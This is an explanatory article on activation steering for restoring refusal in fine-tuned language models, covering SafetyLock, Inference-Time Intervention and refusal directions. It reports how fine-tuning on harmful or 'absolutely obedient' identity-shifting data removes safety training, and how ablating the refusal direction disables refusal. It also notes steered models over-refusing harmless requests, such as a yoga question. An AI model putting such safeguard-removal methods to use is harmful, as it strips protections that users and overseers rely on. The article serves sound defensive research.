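# Restoring refusal in fine-tuned language models by steering activations at inference time

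## Fine-tuning, refusal and steering by added vectors

Companies usually give a language model safety training before releasing it as a chat assistant. This training teaches the model refusal, which means declining certain requests, such as one for malware or a plan for a fraud. Developers often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own so that it does one job better or answers in a house style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and can weaken or remove refusal, even when nothing in the new data is harmful.

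Activation steering is one proposed way to restore refusal after fine-tuning. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes an answer, and leaves the weights unchanged. Below, "the original model" means the safety-trained model before that fine-tuning, and "the fine-tuned model" means the same model afterwards.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on several kinds of data, then gave each 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness score is the average grade, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. The table shows the rate before and after fine-tuning, where an epoch is one pass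 through the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

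The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the head of a conversation.

The first three rows are cheap attacks. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and fine-tuning Llama-2 took five weight updates. The identity-shifting examples contain no harmful text. They train the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its replies with a phrase of agreement. No moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples.

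The last two rows show fine-tuning with no attack intended. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary, widely used instruction datasets, yet a single pass over either at the recommended settings made Llama-2 less safe. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made this worse. The effect was still much smaller than in the attacks, with Llama-2 giving the worst grade of answer to 16.1% of harmful requests.

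Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the effect under tighter control in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They did the safety training of a Llama-2-7B model themselves, so they knew exactly what had gone into it. Its share of unsafe answers rose from 3.33% to 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and to 29.67% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of messenger chats with summaries. Oddly, only 100 list-format questions from Alpaca raised the share to 69.67%, slightly more than 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers did (64.00%).

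Their explanation is that guardrails fail more easily when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used in safety training. The evidence for this is modest. After fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers 80.33% of the time when its safety data resembled SAMSum, and 70.00% of the time when they did not. The difference is about ten points, and the guardrails mostly failed in both cases. Averaged over their tasks, the two kinds of model also differed by about six points before any fine-tuning.

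Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal much more than its general ability. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests to the audio model Kimi-Audio by 53.46 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 5.30. The size of the problem varies a lot between models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited public fine-tuned models and found that a Llama group lost safety on average and a Qwen group did not.

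Developers can try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Filtering the data is hard because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless samples that degrade safety pass the detectors that catch toxic ones. Mixing safety examples into the training data helps to varying degrees. In the Alpaca experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still well above the initial 5.5%. Hsiung and colleagues got a better result by teaching the model to associate a secret trigger phrase with safe answers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 3.67% of answers were unsafe, about the same as before. Prevention can work, but only for someone who controls the fine-tuning run, so anyone who receives a finished model needs a way to repair it.

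### The residual stream and attention heads

To see where a steering vector goes, one needs a rough picture of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models. The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the description that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give, each layer does two things to the vector x of a token:

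y = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = y + MLP(y)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector and pass on the sum. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Bau Lab's course notes trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

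Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector from outside the model can be added in the same way. Every later layer then receives the changed stream as input.

The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head projects the residual stream into a smaller space, gathers information from other tokens there, and projects the result back up to full size. The layer's attention output is the sum of all the heads' results. An intervention can act on the whole residual stream at some layer or, as SafetyLock does, on the output of chosen heads before they project it back. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer or head.

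### Steering as addition

Steering rests on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least approximately, to directions in the space of activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, who survey the field, are careful here: they don't claim that this holds for every concept, layer or model, only that it holds often enough for interventions to work. If there is such a direction v, the basic operation is

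h' = h + α·v

where h is the activation before steering, h' the activation after it, and α (alpha) the steering strength.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. In the original model, the activations for a set of harmful requests average (5, 4), and those for harmless requests average (1, 1). The difference in means is

v = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

This is an arrow of length 5 from the harmless average to the harmful one. In a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, it also points roughly from answering towards refusing. Now a fine-tuned model receives a harmful request and computes h = (2, 1), which is close to the harmless average, and so it answers. With α = 1, steering gives

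h' = (2, 1) + (4, 3) = (6, 4)

which is close to the harmful average. The later layers carry on from there, and if they still work as they did in the original model, the answer will be a refusal.

We can measure how far along the arrow a point lies by multiplying its coordinates by those of v, adding the products and dividing by the length of v. The harmless average lies at 1.4 and the harmful one at 6.4. Steering with α = 1 moved h from 2.2 to 7.2. With α = 0.5, h would have reached 4.7, a little past the midpoint between the two averages, 3.9. With α = 2, it would have reached 12.2, far outside the range where the model's activations normally fall, and there is no particular reason to expect sensible text there.

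The formula also adds the same vector whatever the request. A harmless request with the activation (1, 2) moves to (5, 5), from 2.0 to 7.0 along the arrow, and the model may well refuse that too. Some methods first shrink v to length 1. The same push then needs α = 5, so strengths from different papers are not directly comparable.

Arditi and colleagues tested a real counterpart of the toy example in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they added this vector at a single layer, for every token, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. All of these models had kept their safety training, so the experiment shows that adding the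 vector induces refusal when the refusal mechanism is intact, but not whether it does so after fine-tuning.

### Borrowing the direction from the original model

To restore refusal, one can compute v in the original model, where refusal still works, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations. One runs the original model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests or safe and unsafe answers, and stores the difference between their mean activations at some layer or head. One then adds α·v at the same place in the fine-tuned model while it generates. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method under the name SafetyLock. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so the vector will have the right dimensions. The repair also depends on the vector still pointing towards refusal in the fine-tuned model,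 which has to be tested.

Steering is most appealing to anyone who serves many fine-tuned versions of one model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these versions may outnumber the original by tens of thousands to one. Repeating the safety training for every version uploaded would take computing time and might impair the skill that the customer fine-tuned for. A steering vector has to be extracted only once per original model, and adding it at each token takes almost no computation. The operator can also strengthen, weaken or switch off the steering without changing the customer's weights. If the vector and its strength never change, the operator can instead write it into the model's bias terms, constants that a layer adds anyway, which turns steering into a weight edit.

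Ostermann and colleagues consider this reversibility one of steering's main attractions, but they warn that steering does not guarantee safety or robustness. Models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one direction may also affect concepts stored in others. How steering interacts with earlier safety training is still poorly understood.

### Measures and benchmarks

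The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. One method that takes little compute is string matching, in which a program looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues note that this ignores whether the reply is coherent or harmful. This is a particular problem for steering, because strong steering can garble the text, and a string matcher counts gibberish as a successful attack. It also counts a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then gives the instructions.

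The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that classifies the reply. Arditi and colleagues use Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect harmful content. A judge like this would probably classify gibberish as safe, so a low ASR from a judge doesn't prove that the model refused. The two versions of ASR can therefore differ for the same replies, which makes a figure hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

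The harmfulness score and harmfulness rate also come from a judge, but one that grades answers on a scale up to 5. The average score can be low even when a minority of answers are as harmful as the scale allows. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 had a harmfulness score of only 1.79, yet 16.1% of its answers were graded 5. The rest averaged about 1.2, so most were harmless. Hsiung and colleagues use "harmfulness score" differently, for the percentage of answers that a different judge labels unsafe, which is closer to an ASR.

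None of these measures penalises a model for refusing everything. The over-refusal rate does, since it is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Measuring it again depends on a string matcher or a judge to recognise a refusal.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- AdvBench is a collection of harmful instructions, for which Zhu and colleagues compute ASR by string matching.
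- HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments above, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.
- XSTest tests for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.
- MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions from a wide range of academic and professional subjects, and serves here to check whether a repair has cost the model any ability.

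## What a refusal direction measures

In the original model, the difference in means points towards both harm and refusal. Fine-tuning separates the two, because the fine-tuned model also answers harmful requests. Whether adding the vector restores refusal may then depend on whether it represents the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both.

### The definition and its two tests

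Chat models wrap each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues measure activations at these closing tokens, after the model has read the whole request but before it replies. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. For a given layer and closing token, let x be the residual stream at that token at the start of that layer. The refusal direction r is the difference between the mean of x on the harmful instructions and its mean on the harmless ones. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction, and they kept the most effective one for each model.

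They then tested whether r controls refusal or merely accompanies it. One test removes the direction from an activation:

x' = x − (r̂·x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂·x is how far x lies along it. In the toy example with two numbers, the harmful average lay at 6.4 along this direction and the harmless average at 1.4, and removing the direction would take both to 0. Arditi and colleagues remove it at every layer and token, so the model can't represent anything along it. The other test adds the direction, which is steering with α = 1.

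Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals across the 13 models, which come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the judge model labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

Restoring refusal relies on adding the refusal vector, and the effect of adding it varied a lot between models. Arditi and colleagues scored each vector on 32 harmless instructions by the log-odds that the reply would begin with one of the model's usual refusal tokens. With the vector added, the average was 7.68 for Llama-3 8B, which is close to certainty, and 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, which corresponds to a chance of about 53%. This may be because they picked the vector whose removal best disabled refusal and required only that adding it give a score above zero, so the chosen vector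 was not necessarily the best one for inducing refusal.

The score is also rough. For Llama-3 the refusal token is "I", but a helpful reply can also begin with "I", as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC*. They compute the same differences in means but choose among them by comparing activations, without looking at the output.

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and they say that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

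### Prompts, answers and probes

Other researchers compute their vectors from different material. Take the request "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?"

Arditi and colleagues' method compares a harmful request, such as one about burglary, with a harmless one, such as "How do I paint the walls of my flat?" The activations before the reply differ in topic, in harmfulness, and in whether the model is about to refuse. Averaging over many varied requests reduces the topic difference, but it can't separate harm from refusal, because the original model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in the set. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the term "refusal direction" for a somewhat different contrast, between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it doesn't.

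A second method uses the same request with two different answers, one that refuses and one that complies. For example, "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" is followed by "I can't help you break into someone's home" in one text and "Start with the window at the back" in the other. SafetyLock builds its safety directions from pairs of this kind. The harmfulness of the shared request should largely cancel out in the subtraction, leaving the difference between text that refuses and text that complies, including tone and vocabulary. This method also measures activations on an answer that has already been supplied, whereas the prompt method measures them just before the model starts to answer.

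The third source is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell two sets of activations apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a vector that can steer the model. The training examples can come from prompts or answers. Even on identical data, the probe's vector may differ from the difference in means.

The toy example shows why. The harmful average was (5, 4) and the harmless average (1, 1), a difference of (4, 3). Suppose that the first number varies a lot from request to request, with a standard deviation of 4, and the second hardly at all, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier does best to rely on the second number. If the two numbers vary independently, and equally in both groups, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances:

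(4/16, 3/0.25) = (0.25, 12)

The probe's weight vector points almost entirely along the second number. Its cosine similarity with the difference in means, (4, 3), is 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding the difference in means to the harmless average takes it to (5, 4), which is the harmful average. Moving it the same distance along the probe's weights takes it to about (1.1, 6.0), where hardly any real request lies. So a probe can detect harmful requests very well and still give a poor steering vector.

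One can also train a vector directly for its effect on the output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares the difference in means with two vectors trained on example answers, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. All three vectors steer refusal, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The best evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and first found that the models refused fewer harmful requests without the template's closing tokens. Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama-2's from 100% to 85.3%. The models still received the whole request, so refusal seemed to depend on something they compute at the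 closing tokens.

Zhao and colleagues studied what the model represents at each position by examining its mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes grouped mostly by harmfulness, so a harmful request lay near other harmful requests even if the model answered it. At the last closing token, they grouped by the model's response, so a harmful request that the model answered lay near the harmless requests.

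Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at the last token of the request to get the harmfulness direction, and another at the last closing token to get the refusal direction. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals for up to 94% of these requests and the refusal direction for up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. They speculate that a model uses its representation of harm in deciding whether to refuse, but that this representation isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

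Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task that would distinguish the two. They appended a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct reply for a harmless request is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represented the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

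This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' claim that the refusal direction may not change the model's judgement of harm. The model could also say "No" to refuse, so pushing it towards refusing could hide a change in its judgement. They also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens because it had almost no effect when added only there.

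The refusal direction also varies less across kinds of harm than the harmfulness direction does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. This makes the refusal direction better suited to a repair, since one vector should work for many kinds of harmful request.

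Arditi and colleagues' vector probably measures mostly refusal, because they take it from the closing tokens. But the amount of harmfulness mixed in may vary between models. In nine of the 13 models, they chose a vector from the last token before the reply. In both Llama-3 models, they chose one from the marker directly after the request, one token away from where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness.

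### One direction or several

Llama-2 can evidently still refuse harmful requests without r, which fits badly with the claim in Arditi and colleagues' title that a single direction mediates refusal. They edited the weights of several models so that no layer could write r into the residual stream, which has the same effect as removal. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests. With its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe, it complied with 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The edited Qwen models complied with at least 74% of the requests with or without a system prompt.

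In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more refusal directions. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They then searched for cones of such vectors, where a cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the vectors they sampled from the cone worked poorly.

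Two perpendicular vectors can still act through the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the activations in later layers also pointed less along the other, because the layers in between mix them. So they imposed a stricter condition, that removing either vector must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several vectors that controlled refusal, though each additional one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these vectors together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the difference in means.

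However, they trained all their vectors on the same target replies, which they had produced by steering with the difference in means. They acknowledge that shared targets may keep the vectors from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. Their results show many ways to trigger or suppress much the same behaviour, but it's less clear that a model has several kinds of refusal.

Later work mostly supports the idea that refusal directions have a large part in common and differ in smaller ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but steering with any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

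Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording more tightly by writing 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. Each of these has a nearly identical version that the model should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

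Cheng and colleagues suggest why such different vectors have the same effect. They found that about a tenth of the connections between a model's components accounted for 85% of the effect of steering. The sets of connections for their three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set for one vector worked well for the others. The vectors mostly change the information that attention heads pass on, rather than which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83%.

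The dispute matters more for attacks than for repairs, because an attacker has to remove every route to refusal, while a repair needs only one that still works. But if most routes pass through the same later connections, fine-tuning that damages those connections could make all of the vectors fail.

### What fine-tuning breaks

To refuse a request, the model must represent it as harmful, turn that representation into a signal to refuse, and express that signal in words. Fine-tuning could interfere with any of these steps.

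Zhao and colleagues tested the first two. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, until the models began to accept harmful requests they hadn't seen in training. The models' representation of those requests as harmful, measured at the last token of the request, hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used.

They then computed a new difference in means between harmless requests and the harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now answered, using its activations at the last closing token. Adding this vector made the model refuse harmless requests at a high rate, though the rate was slightly lower after training on more examples. The vector should have had no particular effect if fine-tuning had erased the refusal signal, so some of the old contrast survived, and the later layers could still turn it into a refusal. Because this vector came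 from the fine-tuned model, the result doesn't establish that one from the original model would work as well.

The training data may also have favoured this outcome, because the compliant answers came from the model itself with the refusal direction subtracted. Fine-tuning on such answers teaches the model to behave as though that direction were weaker, and it could probably learn this without changing its representation of harm. Compliant answers from another source might damage that representation more.

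In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong and colleagues (2024) found more damage. They compared fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples with fine-tuning on identity-shifting examples, which train a model to be absolutely obedient. Only the explicitly harmful examples strongly disrupted the model's recognition of harmful requests, but both kinds disrupted the later steps, in which the model opens its reply with a refusal and carries it through.

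The two studies disagree about explicitly harmful data, so it is too early to say that fine-tuning leaves recognition of harm intact. Both also study deliberate attacks, whereas most developers who need to restore refusal have fine-tuned on harmless data such as Alpaca. Harmless data probably changes a model's representation of harm less than harmful data does, but neither study tests this.

The possible kinds of damage lead to different predictions for a repair that adds a refusal vector:

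- **Fine-tuning has weakened the refusal signal.** In the toy example, the midpoint between the two averages lay at 3.9 along the arrow. Suppose that harmful requests now reach only 3.4, while harmless ones stay at 1.4. A push of 1 takes the harmful requests to 4.4 and the harmless ones to 2.4, so a small fixed vector should restore refusal at little cost.
- **The model recognises harm but no longer produces a refusal signal.** Both kinds of request now lie near 1.4, and any push that makes the model refuse one will make it refuse the other. The harmfulness direction still separates them, though, so gated steering could work, using the harmfulness direction to decide when to add the refusal vector. Adding the harmfulness direction itself should do little, because the model already represents these requests as harmful and answers them anyway.
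- **The model no longer recognises harm.** Adding the refusal vector can still cause refusals, since it bypasses recognition. But the fine-tuned model has no usable signal for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it will over-refuse unless something outside it, such as the original model or a separate classifier, does the sorting.
- **The later layers no longer turn the signal into a refusal.** Adding the vector should then have little effect at ordinary strengths, and a stronger push may garble the text before it produces a refusal.

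Zhao and colleagues' results fit the first two cases best and are evidence against the last, at least for the fine-tuning they tried. Leong and colleagues' results make the third a real possibility after training on openly harmful data. Counting only refusals of harmful requests can't distinguish the first three cases, because strong enough steering would produce refusals in all of them. Telling them apart also requires measuring how the steered model treats harmless requests.

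## The SafetyLock procedure and its safety results

SafetyLock computes its vectors in the original model and adds them to the output of a few attention heads in the fine-tuned model. It takes most of its procedure from an earlier method for making models more truthful.

### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that a probe trained on the activations of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, could tell true answers from false ones. The probe's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's generated answers. The activations apparently contained information about truth that did not reach the output, much as some fine-tuned models still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

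Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They ran the model on every question with an answer attached and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best one, for a head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the answers correctly. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) steers only the K heads with the most accurate probes, and they settled on 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

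They then compared two possible steering directions for each head, the probe's weights and the difference in means between true and false answers. The metric multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steered along a random direction, 34.8% along the probe's weights, and 42.3% along the difference in means. As in the earlier toy example, the probe's weights made a poor steering vector, although the probes were useful for choosing heads. Steering every head instead of a selection gave only 35.4%, even at its best strength.

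ITI also raised the score of a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues computed its directions in the fine-tuned model itself. Zhu and colleagues' main addition is to take them from the original model.

### From answer pairs to directions

SafetyLock replaces true and false answers with safe and unsafe ones:

1. Run the original model on pairs of texts that share a request, one with a safe answer and one with an unsafe answer, and record the output of every attention head.
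2. For each head, train a logistic probe (a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into a probability) to tell safe from unsafe, using 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing.
3. Keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate on the test data.
4. For each of these heads, average the activations over the last r tokens of the safe answers, do the same for the unsafe answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the head's safety direction, θ (theta).
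5. Measure how much the head's activations vary, to set the scale of the push.
6. While the fine-tuned model generates, add the scaled direction, multiplied by α, to the output of each chosen head at every new token, before the head projects its result back into the residual stream.

Only step 6 involves the fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues call the product of the first five steps the Meta-SafetyLock, and extracting it takes about 2 to 10 minutes per original model. Adding it to a fine-tuned model then takes less than 0.01 seconds, the figure they advertise. This is plausible because the step only attaches existing vectors, but it leaves out the extraction and any testing of the repaired model. For an operator with 10,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, extraction and distribution together would take between a few minutes and about a quarter of an hour, and testing would take much longer.

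The probes in step 2 show which heads carry information about safety, not which heads affect whether the model refuses. A head could distinguish safe from unsafe answers perfectly yet have little influence on the reply. In Llama-3 8B, the most accurate head was in the 31st of 32 layers, whereas Li and colleagues found information about truth mostly in early to middle layers. A head so close to the output may only detect that the text sounds like a refusal. It could still be useful for steering, since the aim is to produce such text.

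SafetyLock averages activations over the last r tokens of the answer, whereas ITI uses only the last token. That token is often a full stop, so its activation may depend a lot on how the answer ends. Zhu and colleagues say that using more tokens makes the directions more robust and easier to transfer. But these tokens still come from the end of an answer, while steering starts at the first token of the reply, the point that determines whether the model refuses or complies. The method assumes that much the same direction separates safe from unsafe text at both points.

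### One head in numbers

Suppose that a head's output has two numbers instead of the 128 in Llama-3. Over the last r tokens, its activations average (1.0, 0.8) for safe answers and (0.2, 0.2) for unsafe ones, so

θ = (1.0, 0.8) − (0.2, 0.2) = (0.8, 0.6)

This vector has length 1. Suppose also that, across all the answers, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second has a standard deviation of 1.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

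In the main text of the SafetyLock paper, the shift to number d of the head's output is

α · |θ_d| · θ_d · std(x_d)

where std(x_d) is the standard deviation of that number. With α = 5, the first number moves by 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 and the second by 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.25. The formula includes θ_d twice. The product |θ_d| · std(x_d) is the standard deviation of θ_d · x_d, so the formula first weights each number by θ_d to measure its spread, and then multiplies by θ_d again to set the direction.

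The paper's mathematical appendix has a different formula, α · θ_d · std(x_d), without the factor |θ_d|. ITI differs from both because it uses a single standard deviation for the whole head. It measures how far each activation lies along θ and takes the standard deviation of those distances, σ (sigma). In the example,

σ = √(0.8² × 0.5² + 0.6² × 1.25²) = 0.85

The shift is then α · σ · θ, with θ scaled to length 1. Some researchers leave out the standard deviation σ. One of the baselines in *BarrierSteer* (2026), a paper on another steering method, adds the difference in means with α = 1.

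| Rule | Shift to number d | Shift in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock, main text | α · \|θ_d\| · θ_d · std(x_d) | (1.6, 2.25) with α = 5 |
| SafetyLock, appendix | α · θ_d · std(x_d) | (2.0, 3.75) with α = 5 |
| ITI | α · σ · θ_d | (3.4, 2.55) with α = 5 |
| Plain difference in means | α · θ_d | (0.8, 0.6) with α = 1 |

ITI and the plain difference in means push exactly along θ. Both SafetyLock formulas push in a different direction, in this case more towards the second number, which varies more but differs less between safe and unsafe answers. In the main formula, the extra |θ_d| partly offsets this by giving more weight to numbers with a large difference.

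In both SafetyLock formulas, the push also grows faster than the activations. If one head carries the same information as another but has activations twice as large, its push should be twice as large too. Under ITI it is, because σ doubles and the length of θ stays at 1. In the SafetyLock formulas, θ_d and std(x_d) both double, so the push becomes four times as large under the appendix formula and eight times as large under the main one. A few heads with large activations could therefore dominate the repair.

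Scaling each θ to length 1 first would solve this, but the appendix defines θ as the plain difference in means. Scaling would also change what α means in the main formula. In a length-1 vector with 128 entries, each entry is typically about 0.09 in size, so the extra factor |θ_d| would reduce the push to roughly a tenth. An α of 5 in SafetyLock therefore can't be compared with the α of 15 that Li and colleagues chose, which moves each head by 15 standard deviations along its direction.

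Now suppose that the fine-tuned model receives a harmful request and the head's output is (0.1, 0.3). SafetyLock's main formula changes it to

(0.1, 0.3) + (1.6, 2.25) = (1.7, 2.55)

This moves the head's output along θ from 0.26 to 2.89. The average is 0.28 for unsafe answers and 1.28 for safe ones, so the steered output ends up well beyond the typical safe answer. That might be acceptable for one head, since its output is only a small part of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

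Zhu and colleagues explain how such a shift changes the reply in terms of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The model converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry", with a score of 1, and "Sure", with a score of 3. The probability of "Sorry" is then 12%. If steering adds 2 to the score of "Sorry" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Sure", the probability of "Sorry" rises to 73%.

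The SafetyLock derivation multiplies the head's shift by the matrix that produces the token scores, as if there were no layers in between. This is a fair approximation for a head near the output. A shift to an earlier head passes through many more layers, so its effect on the scores depends on everything else in the residual stream. The derivation also assumes, without showing it, that the scores of "harmful tokens" fall. Few tokens are harmful in themselves, and steering more likely works by raising the probability of the opening words of a refusal.

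### The same repair as a change of bias

SafetyLock's push doesn't depend on the request. Write a_h for the output of head h in the fine-tuned model, s_h for the shift that SafetyLock adds to it, and Q_h for the matrix that projects the head's output back into the residual stream. If x is the token's vector before the attention step, the vector after it is

x' = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + s_h) = x + Σ Q_h a_h + Σ Q_h s_h

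where Σ means the sum over all heads in the layer, and s_h is zero for heads that SafetyLock leaves alone. The sum Σ Q_h a_h varies with the text, because the heads' outputs do. The sum Σ Q_h s_h never varies, since the shifts were fixed at extraction and Q_h is part of the model's weights. One can therefore compute this sum once for each layer and store it as a bias.

In the example, suppose the residual stream has three numbers and Q turns an output (p, q) into (p, q, p − q). For the harmful request, the head's contribution changes from (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) to (1.7, 2.55, −0.85). For a harmless request with the output (0.9, 0.5), it changes from (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) to (2.5, 2.75, −0.25). The difference is (1.6, 2.25, −0.65) both times.

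Li and colleagues pointed out this equivalence for ITI and released a Llama-2 7B model with the constants written into its biases. The equivalence is exact only if the steering also covers the tokens of the request. A bias acts on every token the model processes, whereas SafetyLock as described acts during generation and does not steer most of the request. Fine-tuning may also have changed the matrices Q_h, so an operator who wants the bias version should compute the constants separately for each fine-tuned model, which takes only a few small matrix multiplications.

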